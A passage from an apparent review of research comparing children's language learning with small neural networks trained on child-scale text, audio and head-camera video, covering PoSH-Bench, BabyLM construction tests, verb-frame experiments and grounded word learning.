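By this standard, the early successes look modest. Trained on 10 million filtered words, transformers averaged 62 percent over the nine tests and 5-gram models averaged 58 percent. The 5-gram models did better on question formation (61 percent against 56) and equally well on *wanna*. So although Yang and colleagues report that transformers score above chance on questions after 10 million words, this doesn't show that the transformers had learned the structural rule.

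Another weakness of the *wanna* test is that its two sentences contain different question words. "When does Tom wanna sleep?" may be more probable than "Who does Tom wanna sleep?" just because *when* goes better with *sleep*. The original GPT-2, which was trained on far more text than any of these models, averaged 95 percent on islands but scored only 44 percent on this test, worse than a 5-gram model. The test therefore probably doesn't measure much grammar.

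Two of the three island tests are more convincing. The other mostly contrasts sentences such as "What did the girl know that Tom bought?" with the same sentence with *whether* in place of *that*. *That* is a much more common word, and one 5-gram model got every pair right. In the relative-clause test, the transformer trained on 100 million words scored 65 percent and the 5-gram model scored 36 percent. In the test with *after*, they scored 94 and 80 percent. Both sentences of a pair in these two tests contain the same words in a different order, so word frequency can't explain the results. The transformers' lead over the 5-gram models is the best evidence in PoSH-Bench that networks can learn something about a disputed rule from this much text.

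The binding average combines a high score with a low one. After 100 million words, transformers scored 91 percent on pairs like the one in the table of examples, where *himself* refers to the nearest noun. They scored 55 percent on the other binding test, which mixes sentences like "The boy said that Tom's mother liked herself" with ones like "The girl said that the man who helped the woman hurt himself". A learner that always matched the pronoun to the nearest noun would get the first kind right and the second kind wrong, and would do very well on the easier test. The scores fit that strategy better than they fit knowledge of the structural rule, though Yang and colleagues don't report the two kinds of sentence separately.

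In the studies that Yang and colleagues collected, children's accuracy on binding rose from 58 percent at age four to 89 percent at six. Their accuracy on question formation rose from 38 percent before the age of about four years and seven months to 80 percent in the following year or so. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the transformers' scores, because the children had to produce questions or act out sentences, which is harder than choosing between two. The change over time is more informative, since children improve sharply within a year or two while the transformers' scores for questions stay flat.

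Bazin and colleagues raise two further objections to minimal pairs in general. First, people can judge a single sentence without seeing an alternative, so the models face an easier task. Second, the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its meaning. Pairing sentences cancels out this effect only if both mean nearly the same thing, which is not true of the pairs with *when* and *who*.

### Adding biases

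If networks learn less efficiently than children, perhaps they lack the right inductive bias. Yang and colleagues tried three biases, each based on an idea about how children learn, using the 10-million-word filtered corpus.

The mildest intervention was a short period of training on strings of brackets before any English. Every opening bracket in these strings needs a matching closing one, so the network has to keep track of several unfinished pairs, as a listener does with one clause inside another. The second was much stronger. A program worked out the grammatical links between the words of each sentence, and training then pushed the network's attention toward closely linked words. The third imitated a small working memory that grows. It subtracted a penalty from the attention score of each earlier word in proportion to its distance, and multiplied the penalty by 0.6 with each pass through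 the text. After ten passes, the penalty was about 0.6% of its original size.

The network trained with grammatical links did best on BLiMP, Zorro and a third general test, and the one with the growing memory came next. But neither these biases nor the brackets produced consistent gains on PoSH-Bench, and the details differ between the two versions of the paper. In the first, the network with grammatical links did worst on PoSH-Bench, and the brackets helped with question formation. In the revised version, the network with grammatical links did slightly better than the others, mainly because of question formation, and brackets combined with the growing memory helped with islands. These effects change too much between versions to support a theory of what children need.

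Surprisingly, even explicit information about sentence structure did little to help the models learn rules that depend on it. Yang and colleagues suggest that children may need several biases working together, or that the same biases would work better if built into models in other ways. The result is also a reason for caution about BLiMP, because a change can raise a model's general grammar score without improving its performance on the disputed constructions.

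In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths developed a more flexible way to supply a bias. They started with a Bayesian model, whose prior specifies which languages are likely before any data arrive. They drew many artificial languages from this prior and trained a neural network on one after another, adjusting its starting weights so that it could learn the next language from few examples. The network then learned new artificial patterns from small samples, as a Bayesian model can. It also learned aspects of English syntax from natural sentences, which such Bayesian models usually can't handle.

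The network's starting weights encode the expectations as soft preferences that don't rule out any language. This makes the idea of an innate bias more concrete and shows that such a bias need not be a universal grammar. But McCoy and Griffiths chose the prior, so their success doesn't show whether children are born with anything like it.

### Rare constructions and the meanings of verbs

Other studies have found more learning in child-scale models by looking beyond the classic examples. In *BabyLM's First Constructions*, Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) tested eight models from the 2024 challenge on unusual English patterns. They hid a word and measured the probability each model gave it. For example, in "He has not been put on trial, let alone found guilty", a model that has learned the construction should give the hidden *let* a probability close to 1 when *alone* is visible.

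GPT-BERT, trained on 100 million words, gave *let* and *alone* an average probability of about 94 percent. For *much less*, which can replace *let alone*, the averages were 62 percent for *much* and 52 percent for *less*. *Much less* occurred more often in the training text, 765 times compared with 439 for *let alone*, but only about 100 of those cases could be replaced by *let alone*. Most were ordinary comparisons such as "John worked much less than Mary". Nearly all the cases of *let alone* were the same construction. The model's learning therefore depended on how consistently a phrase was used as well as how often it occurred.

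A harder test used sentences that look alike but differ in structure. "It was so big that it fell over" needs *so* because the size caused the fall, whereas *so* is optional in "I was so certain that I saw you" because the certainty didn't cause anything. GPT-BERT gave *so* a higher probability in the causal sentence in about 93 percent of comparisons, where chance is 50 percent. When the model was trained on 10 million words, the figure was 85 percent.

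The models also completed patterns such as "day upon day" with nouns that had never appeared in that pattern during training. GPT-BERT gave the right noun an average probability of 81 percent after training on 100 million words, but only 18 percent after 10 million. The pattern resembles the ABA sequences from the infant experiments, with a fixed word in the middle, and the model had to match the first and last words. The models did much worse on idioms. GPT-BERT scored 55 at telling figurative uses from literal ones, where chance is 50, and even RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, scored only 69. Each idiom has to be learned separately, and people also learn many of them late.

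Rozner and colleagues conclude that many constructions are learnable from a realistic amount of text. They acknowledge that they tested the amount of text, not the kind. GPT-BERT's training data included the web pages and machine-generated textbooks described above, and phrases like *let alone* are probably more common there than in speech to a toddler. The models could also use the words on both sides of the gap, whereas a listener partway through a sentence has heard only the words so far.

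Verb meanings offer a test with more realistic text. A child can link *cat* to the animal in the room, but *think* and *want* describe nothing visible, and people often say *eat* when nobody is eating. The psychologist Lila Gleitman proposed in 1990 that children also learn a verb's meaning from the sentences it appears in, an idea called syntactic bootstrapping. The verb in "Abigail is blicking Betty" probably describes something that Abigail does to Betty, while the verb in "Abigail and Betty are blicking" probably doesn't. Letitia Naigles found that two-year-olds use this difference to choose between two possible meanings of a new verb. In another experiment, adults watched silent videos of mothers and children and guessed a missing word. They correctly guessed 45 percent of the nouns but only 15 percent of the verbs. When they got the grammatical frames of the sentences instead of the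 videos, they identified 52 percent of the verbs.

Zhu, McCoy and Frank (2025), in *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited*, tested whether the same information matters to networks learning from speech to children. They trained small models on about 10 million tokens from CHILDES, in three versions:

| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | you can eat your supper when it's cooked |
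| Neighboring words replaced | you can eat your one when it's built |
| Word order scrambled | can when cooked eat it's your you supper |

The second version replaces the neighboring words, which keeps the grammatical frame of *eat* but removes the clue that *supper* and *cooked* provide. The third scrambles the words, which keeps the clue but removes the frame. The models were then tested on normal sentences, where they had to supply a missing verb or choose between the original verb and a substitute. Both changes lowered performance. Scrambling did more harm, especially for verbs about mental states, such as *think*, for which frames also help people most. For nouns, replacing the neighboring words did more harm than scrambling.

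The result for nouns is good evidence that training on scrambled sentences impaired what the models learned about verbs, rather than just making the normal sentences in the test unfamiliar. Unfamiliar word order should have hurt nouns too. The experiment shows that the sentence frames in speech to children contain usable information about verbs, and that a general learner picks it up. "Meaning" here is limited to knowing which sentences a verb fits into, since the models had no access to the events that verbs describe. Zhu and colleagues could not have run this experiment with children, because it would have required raising them on scrambled sentences.

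### Do these models answer Chomsky?

Yang and colleagues think their results challenge the claim that these rules can be acquired only through innate syntax, because networks without built-in grammar learned some of them from child-scale text. Bazin and colleagues are more skeptical and argue that the BabyLM results don't support writers such as Piantadosi who say that language models have refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument. Small models do worse than people on every grammar test, and they do worst on the constructions that the argument is about. Bazin and colleagues add that the results don't prove the argument correct either, since a general learner might still succeed.

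The two conclusions are compatible, and they differ largely because they apply different standards. A single general learner that mastered the rules with a child's input would be enough to show that innate syntax is not the only route. To explain how children learn, it would also have to learn as reliably and as quickly as they do. The models clearly fail the second standard. On the first, Yang and colleagues count scores above chance as progress, but a score of 56 percent on question formation isn't mastery, and 5-gram models do better. Bazin and colleagues take their figure of 0.65 at 10 million words from the benchmark's first version. The revised average is 0.62, partly because it weights the nine tests equally instead of the four categories. Neither number affects their argument, though both hide large differences between rules.

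Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, explain why a model's success can be more informative than its failure. If a model learns a rule without any relevant advantage over a child, then a child could in principle learn that rule without the bias that the model lacks. It is much easier to remove a model's advantages than to give it everything a child has, so researchers can more easily produce a convincing success than a convincing failure.

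Current models still have advantages over children that could make their successes weaker evidence about how children learn, including punctuation, edited writing, text already divided into words, exact memory and repeated passes through the text. Wilcox and colleagues don't think the division into words matters much for arguments about syntax. The repeated passes are harder to dismiss, because nobody has shown how many of them correspond to a child's memory of what it has heard.

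With these caveats, the case for learning without innate syntax is strongest for islands of the *after* type, verb frames and constructions like *let alone*. For *himself* and *herself*, the models may have found a shortcut that fails in complex sentences. On question formation, they have done no better than local word sequences allow. Yet the original GPT-2, which has nearly the same design as the transformers that failed, gets 79 percent of these questions right. Networks of this kind can therefore learn at least much of the question rule from text, but they seem to need far more language than children do. Universal grammar could explain that difference, but so could a better general learning procedure or information that reaches children and never appears in a transcript.

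## What text leaves out: sound, sight and conversation

A network trained on transcripts has one advantage over an infant, because someone has already turned the sound into words. But transcripts leave out nearly everything else, including the speaker's voice and face, the objects in the room and any reply to what the learner says. These missing inputs might explain why children need so much less language than networks to learn grammar. If so, adding them to a network's training should help it learn, and researchers have now tried this with sound, images and conversation.

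### Learning from raw audio

The written word "bit" is always the same three letters, but the spoken word never sounds exactly the same twice, because it changes with the speaker, the speed, the mood and the room. Räsänen (2026), in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*, points out that the units of speech depend on each other. The vowels in "bit" and "bat" are different phonemes because they distinguish two words, but words consist of phonemes, so an infant can't simply learn either one first.

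Some recent models start with neither. In contrastive predictive coding, a network turns each hundredth of a second of sound into a list of numbers, then uses the lists so far to predict later ones. It only has to tell the true continuation from snippets taken from elsewhere in the recording, not predict the exact sound. Background noise rarely helps with that, so the network can leave it out of the lists, but patterns in which speech sounds tend to follow which help a great deal.

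STELA, a model that Marvin Lavechin, Emmanuel Dupoux and others have used in several experiments, adds two steps. A program sorts the network's codes into a fixed set of categories, and a recurrent network learns to predict the next category, much as a language model predicts the next token. STELA can therefore assign a probability to any stretch of sound, so researchers can test it with minimal pairs. If it has learned the word "camp", for example, it should assign "camp" a higher probability than the invented "pamp".

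A separate test measures whether the model distinguishes phonemes. The model receives two recordings of "bat" and one of "bit". It passes if its code for the second "bat" is closer to its code for the first "bat" than to its code for "bit".

In a 2025 study that Räsänen describes, Lavechin and others trained STELA, a model, on up to 3,200 hours of audiobooks in English or French. It scored 75 percent on the phonemes of its training language after 50 hours and 81 percent after 3,200. It always did worse on the other language, as infants come to do. But infants lose the ability to hear some foreign contrasts, while STELA kept improving on foreign phonemes. The comparison may be unfair, because experimenters mostly test infants on contrasts that their own language lacks, and STELA's score covered all foreign contrasts. STELA was much worse at learning words. After 3,200 hours, it picked the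 real word over a made-up one in 63 percent of pairs, where guessing would score 50.

An American child hears an estimated 300 to 1,000 hours of speech a year, so 3,200 hours is about what the most talkative families provide in three years. But speech at home doesn't sound like an audiobook. *BabySLM* (Lavechin, Sy and colleagues, 2023) tested models that had learned from more realistic speech. Its grammar test used short phrases of the kind children hear, such as "The good mom", along with ungrammatical versions, such as "The mom good".

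| Model | Training input | Hours of speech | Words against nonwords | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | Audio from children's daily lives | 1,024 | 49.5% | 50.3% |
| STELA | Audio of parents and children interacting | 128 | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| LSTM | The same interactions as phonemes | 128 | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| LSTM | The same interactions as written words | 128 | not tested | 65.1% |
| BabyBERTa, a transformer | Transcripts of speech to children | about 533 | not tested | 70.4% |

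The three models with 128 hours are the most informative, because they learned from the same 1.2 million words in different forms. STELA also makes its predictions with an LSTM, so the main difference is whether the model had to find its own units. The LSTM learned some grammar from written words, but from audio it learned none that the test could detect.

Noise is part of the problem. When Lavechin and colleagues trained STELA on 1,024 hours of audiobooks instead of recordings of daily life, its word score rose well above chance, though its grammar score reached only 52.8 percent. People at home mumble, speak from across the room and talk over the television, whereas the test items used a clear synthetic voice. A model could therefore have learned something about noisy speech and still failed the test. Lavechin and colleagues reply that infants handle the same switch from noisy to clear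 speech whenever they visit a laboratory, and that a model of infants should too.

In later work with home recordings, STELA lacked the advantage for the language it was trained on that it had shown with audiobooks. It regained part of this advantage when researchers added biases for separating speech from other sounds and one speaker from another. These biases concern hearing rather than grammar, and infants plausibly have them. Newborns, for instance, can follow a pattern of syllables while the voices change at random.

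Training on more audio may help, but the amount soon exceeds what a young child hears. BabyHuBERT, one of the models that *BabAR* (2026) compares, was trained on 13,000 hours of recordings from children's daily lives, over four times what a child in a talkative American family hears by the age of three. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) reports that even when data isn't limited to what a child hears, models trained on speech lag far behind text-trained ones in syntax and meaning.

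So far, networks have learned less from sound than from text. Sound carries stress, melody and pauses that transcripts omit, and infants use them, but current networks lose more from having to find the words in the sound than they gain from these cues. A text-trained model that learns some grammar from 10 million words has therefore solved an easier problem than a child who learns it from the same amount of speech.

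### Pairing words with objects

Infants also have to learn what words mean. When a parent says "look at the ball" in a room full of toys, the infant hears several words and sees many objects they could refer to. The infant can't work out which word goes with which object from one such moment, but can from many together. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

In 2008, Linda Smith and Chen Yu tested whether infants aged 12 and 14 months could learn which words go with which objects by tracking how often they occur together. On each trial, the infants saw two unfamiliar objects and heard two made-up words, with nothing to show which word belonged to which object. The session covered six words and took less than four minutes. If each word came up ten times, its own object would be on the screen all ten times, and each of the other five only about twice. When the infants later heard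 one word and saw two objects, they looked longer at the right one.

This is the same kind of learning as tracking which syllable follows which, except that it links a sound to a sight. The infants need not have counted every pairing, because an infant who guessed one object as a word's meaning, and changed the guess only when that object was missing, would also reach the right answers. Psychologists still disagree about whether learners track several possible meanings at once.

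Seeing objects might even help infants find words in speech. Räsänen describes networks that learned to match photographs with spoken captions. The networks also developed internal codes for phonemes, syllables and words, along with some information about where words begin and end, although they weren't trained to identify any of these. Khorrami and Räsänen then cut the number of naming events to match how often parents name 80 common objects, simulating between two and six months of experience. The network learned words from so few examples only if it had first been trained on speech without pictures. That fits the order in infants, who detect patterns in syllables months before they know many words.

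These networks had captions that described the picture, and parents seldom talk like that.

### What a network learns from a child's own view

Researchers have attached small cameras to infants' heads to find out what infants see when they hear a word. In *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience*, Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023) used recordings of one boy between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They trained networks on 225,000 tokens of speech to him, between 0.5 and 4 percent of what a child hears in two years.

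An LSTM learned from words alone where nouns and verbs belong in a sentence. It was right 98 percent of the time, whereas always answering "verb" would have scored 65 percent. It scored 68 percent on agreement within a noun phrase ("this toy", not "this toys"), but only 56 percent on agreement between subject and verb.

Wang and colleagues then gave the LSTM a frame of video with each sentence. Its perplexity fell from 24.8 to 22.1, or about 0.17 bits per word, with the largest gains for nouns and verbs. A simpler network reached almost the same perplexity, 22.2, without images by predicting each word from the words immediately before and after it. The images also had little effect on how the LSTM organized its vocabulary. The similarities between its word vectors with images correlated at 0.82 with the similarities without them.

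In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and others used 61 hours of the same boy's video to study word meaning rather than prediction. Their model turns a video frame into one vector and an utterance into another. Training makes the two vectors more alike if the frame and the utterance occurred together, and less alike if they didn't. If many utterances containing "ball" accompany frames that show a ball, the word and the object end up with similar vectors, so the model is a form of cross-situational learner.

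The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from, so guessing would score 25 percent. It chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time when the pictures came from the boy's video and covered 22 categories. With unfamiliar photographs of 64 kinds of object, it scored only about 35 percent.

In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, Vong and Lake (2025) repeated the work with about 500 hours of video from three children and 266,000 automatically transcribed utterances. They trained a separate model for each child, and all three learned to pair words with objects, so the first result was not specific to one family. Other researchers have removed some of the model's unrealistic advantages or added plausible biases. The model in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) learned word meanings in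 a single pass through the video, in the order the child experienced it, so this kind of learning doesn't require repeated passes. *Objects Before Words* (2026) describes a model that first picks out objects and follows them over time. This raised the 2024 model's score on frames from the boy's video by 2.6 percentage points.

### Clean vision and well-matched speech

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, used 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, or about seven months of experience at 4,000 waking hours a year. To test how much the result depends on good vision, the researchers kept the word learning the same and changed only the vision network.

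The model scored 81.6 percent on photographs of 60 common objects when its vision network had trained on 1.7 billion internet images. It scored far lower, about as well as earlier models, when the network had trained only on the children's video. The internet images are a large advantage, since a child would need about 118 years to see them all at one image a second during waking hours.

The child-trained vision network could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, but it helped much less when the model had to learn which of the many things in a cluttered kitchen a word referred to. Infants see better than these networks, perhaps because evolution prepared their visual system, or because they choose where to look and can pick up objects.

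Frank and colleagues also measured how often people talked about something visible to the camera. An AI model classified only 10 percent of utterances as matching the frame, and a check against human judgments suggested the true figure was about 16 percent. Training on the matching utterances alone raised the score to 88.8 percent, and removing them from the full set lowered it sharply. A child who could tell which sentences were about visible things would therefore have a much easier task. But the AI model had already been trained on English, whereas an infant has to rely on clues such as where the speaker is looking.

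Results were much worse in *EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026), which allowed no outside images or text. Lin and colleagues trained the same kind of model on different material and asked it to choose between two options, so guessing would score 50 percent. The alignment score in the table can range from 0 to 1 and measures how much better the language matches its own picture than a random one.

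| Training data | Alignment | Matching words to pictures | Matching sentences to pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infants' head-camera video, 863 hours | 0.012 | 53.4% | 53.8% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 60.6% | 51.6% |
| Photographs with captions | 0.916 | 68.8% | 64.1% |

Lin and colleagues blame the poor match between what infants see and hear. To test this, they gave the wrong captions to a growing share of the photographs. The model's overall score fell from 66.5 percent with correct captions to 48.8 percent when all of them were wrong. But it still scored 61.2 percent with three quarters of the captions wrong, well above the 53.6 percent it reached with infants' video. Poor matching is therefore probably only part of the explanation, and weak vision is likely another. On a combined measure of object recognition, vision networks trained on infants' video scored about 50, against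 76 for a standard network trained on internet images.

None of this helped with grammar. Lin and colleagues tested the language networks on text alone, before and after the networks learned to connect text with infants' video. A BERT-style network's syntax score fell from 72.9 to 71.8 percent, and a GPT-2-style network's from 61.7 to 55.9. Even captioned photographs made little difference to the BERT-style network, which scored 71.5 percent with them and 71.1 without.

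Images add some information about word meaning beyond which objects words name, but less than text does. Frank and colleagues compared people's judgments of how closely two nouns are related with the distances between word vectors from two models. The correlation was 0.31 for the model that learned from pictures and 0.45 for a simple model that learned from which words occur together. The picture-based model still predicted some of people's judgments that the text-based one missed.

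The models also improve differently from children, with scores that rise steadily from the first few hours of video. One-year-olds have been awake for more hours than the whole video collection contains, yet they recognize few of the test words. They then learn these words very quickly during their second year. Pairing words with sights doesn't produce that acceleration, but better memory, attention or understanding of other people might.

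### Learning from replies

The networks described so far learn from fixed recordings, whereas a child's behavior changes what she hears next. Michael Goldstein and Jennifer Schwade showed in 2008 that this influences even babbling. Infants of about nine months began to copy the sound patterns of their mothers' speech when their mothers responded right after the infants babbled. Infants whose mothers responded just as much, but at unrelated moments, did not.

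Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2025), in *LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning*, argue that passively trained models lack interaction with other people. They treat a large language model as an idealized statistical learner that shows how far exposure alone can go. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues compare this feedback to the reactions a child gets from other people.

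They tested the idea with sentences such as "The dog with the cats is/are", in which people often choose "are" because "cats" is closer to the verb. They compared two versions of GPT-3, one trained with human feedback and one without, on nine types of sentence. The pattern of successes and errors in the version without feedback had no relation to people's (a correlation of −0.04), while the correlation for the version with feedback was 0.86.

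The feedback made the model worse at grammar, and in that way more like people. On sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun after "with", its accuracy fell from 97 to 28 percent. This hardly supports the idea that interaction helps anyone acquire grammar, and Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues doubt that feedback causes these errors in people. They suggest that the errors were already in the training text and that human raters unknowingly favored them. OpenAI may also have changed other things between the two versions. The version without feedback had never learned to follow instructions, so some of its odd answers could reflect confusion about the task.

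In three experiments by Felicity Frinsel and others, participants learned an artificial version of a difficult English alternation ("Mary gave the book to John" and "Mary gave John the book") only when they found out whether their answers were right. Children rarely get such clear feedback.

Few experiments have trained child-scale models through interaction. Liu and colleagues rewarded small models for producing the kind of sentences caregivers tend to reuse. The models produced more grammatical sentences but did not reliably improve on tests of grammar. The BabyLM challenge now has a track, described by Bazin and colleagues, in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one. This resembles a child talking to an adult, but as with machine-generated training text, any gain could come from the enormous amount of text the larger model was trained on.

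The order in which children learn words also suggests that they learn for a purpose. According to *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (Fyshe, 2025), infants begin with words like "mommy" and "hi", while language models begin with the most frequent words, such as "on" and "his". Infants also hear "on" constantly, but saying it doesn't help them get what they want.

### Children with less to see or less speech addressed to them

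Blind children learn language without great difficulty, which suggests that children's efficiency as learners doesn't come from seeing what people are talking about. In the 1980s, Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman found that blind children acquired English grammar and even learned words for seeing. When they asked a blind girl, Kelli, to "look up", she raised her hands, while sighted children in blindfolds tilted their heads back. For her, "look" meant to explore something with her hands, and she distinguished it from "touch". Gleitman's later proposal, syntactic bootstrapping, could explain how blind children learn such verbs.

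Sight does seem to help at the start. In 2024, Erin Campbell and others compared the vocabularies of 40 young blind children with those of sighted children. The blind children were on average about half a year behind, though the delay varied widely from child to child. That agrees with the results from the head-camera models, in which images helped with the names of things but not with grammar. But blind children can touch objects and talk to people, so their success doesn't show that a child could learn from speech alone.

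Interaction is harder to isolate, because no child grows up without it. But Räsänen cites a systematic review by Alejandrina Cristia that found marked differences between populations in how often people vocalize to infants. Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson recorded ten children under three in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico, where adults spoke directly to them for less than four minutes an hour. The children still began to babble, say words and combine them at about the usual ages.

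These milestones are coarse, and ten children are too few to rule out a delay in vocabulary or in later grammar. Within a community, children tend to learn words faster when more of the speech around them refers to things they can see. Still, the Tseltal children are evidence against the idea that children need hours of simplified, sing-song conversation each day to learn efficiently.

It is unclear what they learned from instead. They heard plenty of talk between other people, and if they learned from it, much of their learning was closer to a network's passive exposure than supporters of interaction suggest. Bazin and colleagues doubt that all speech helps children equally, and think words from a television may matter less than words from a parent. If overheard conversation also helps little, then a few minutes of interaction an hour were enough for these children to start talking, and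 interaction must be far more effective than anything researchers have built into a model.
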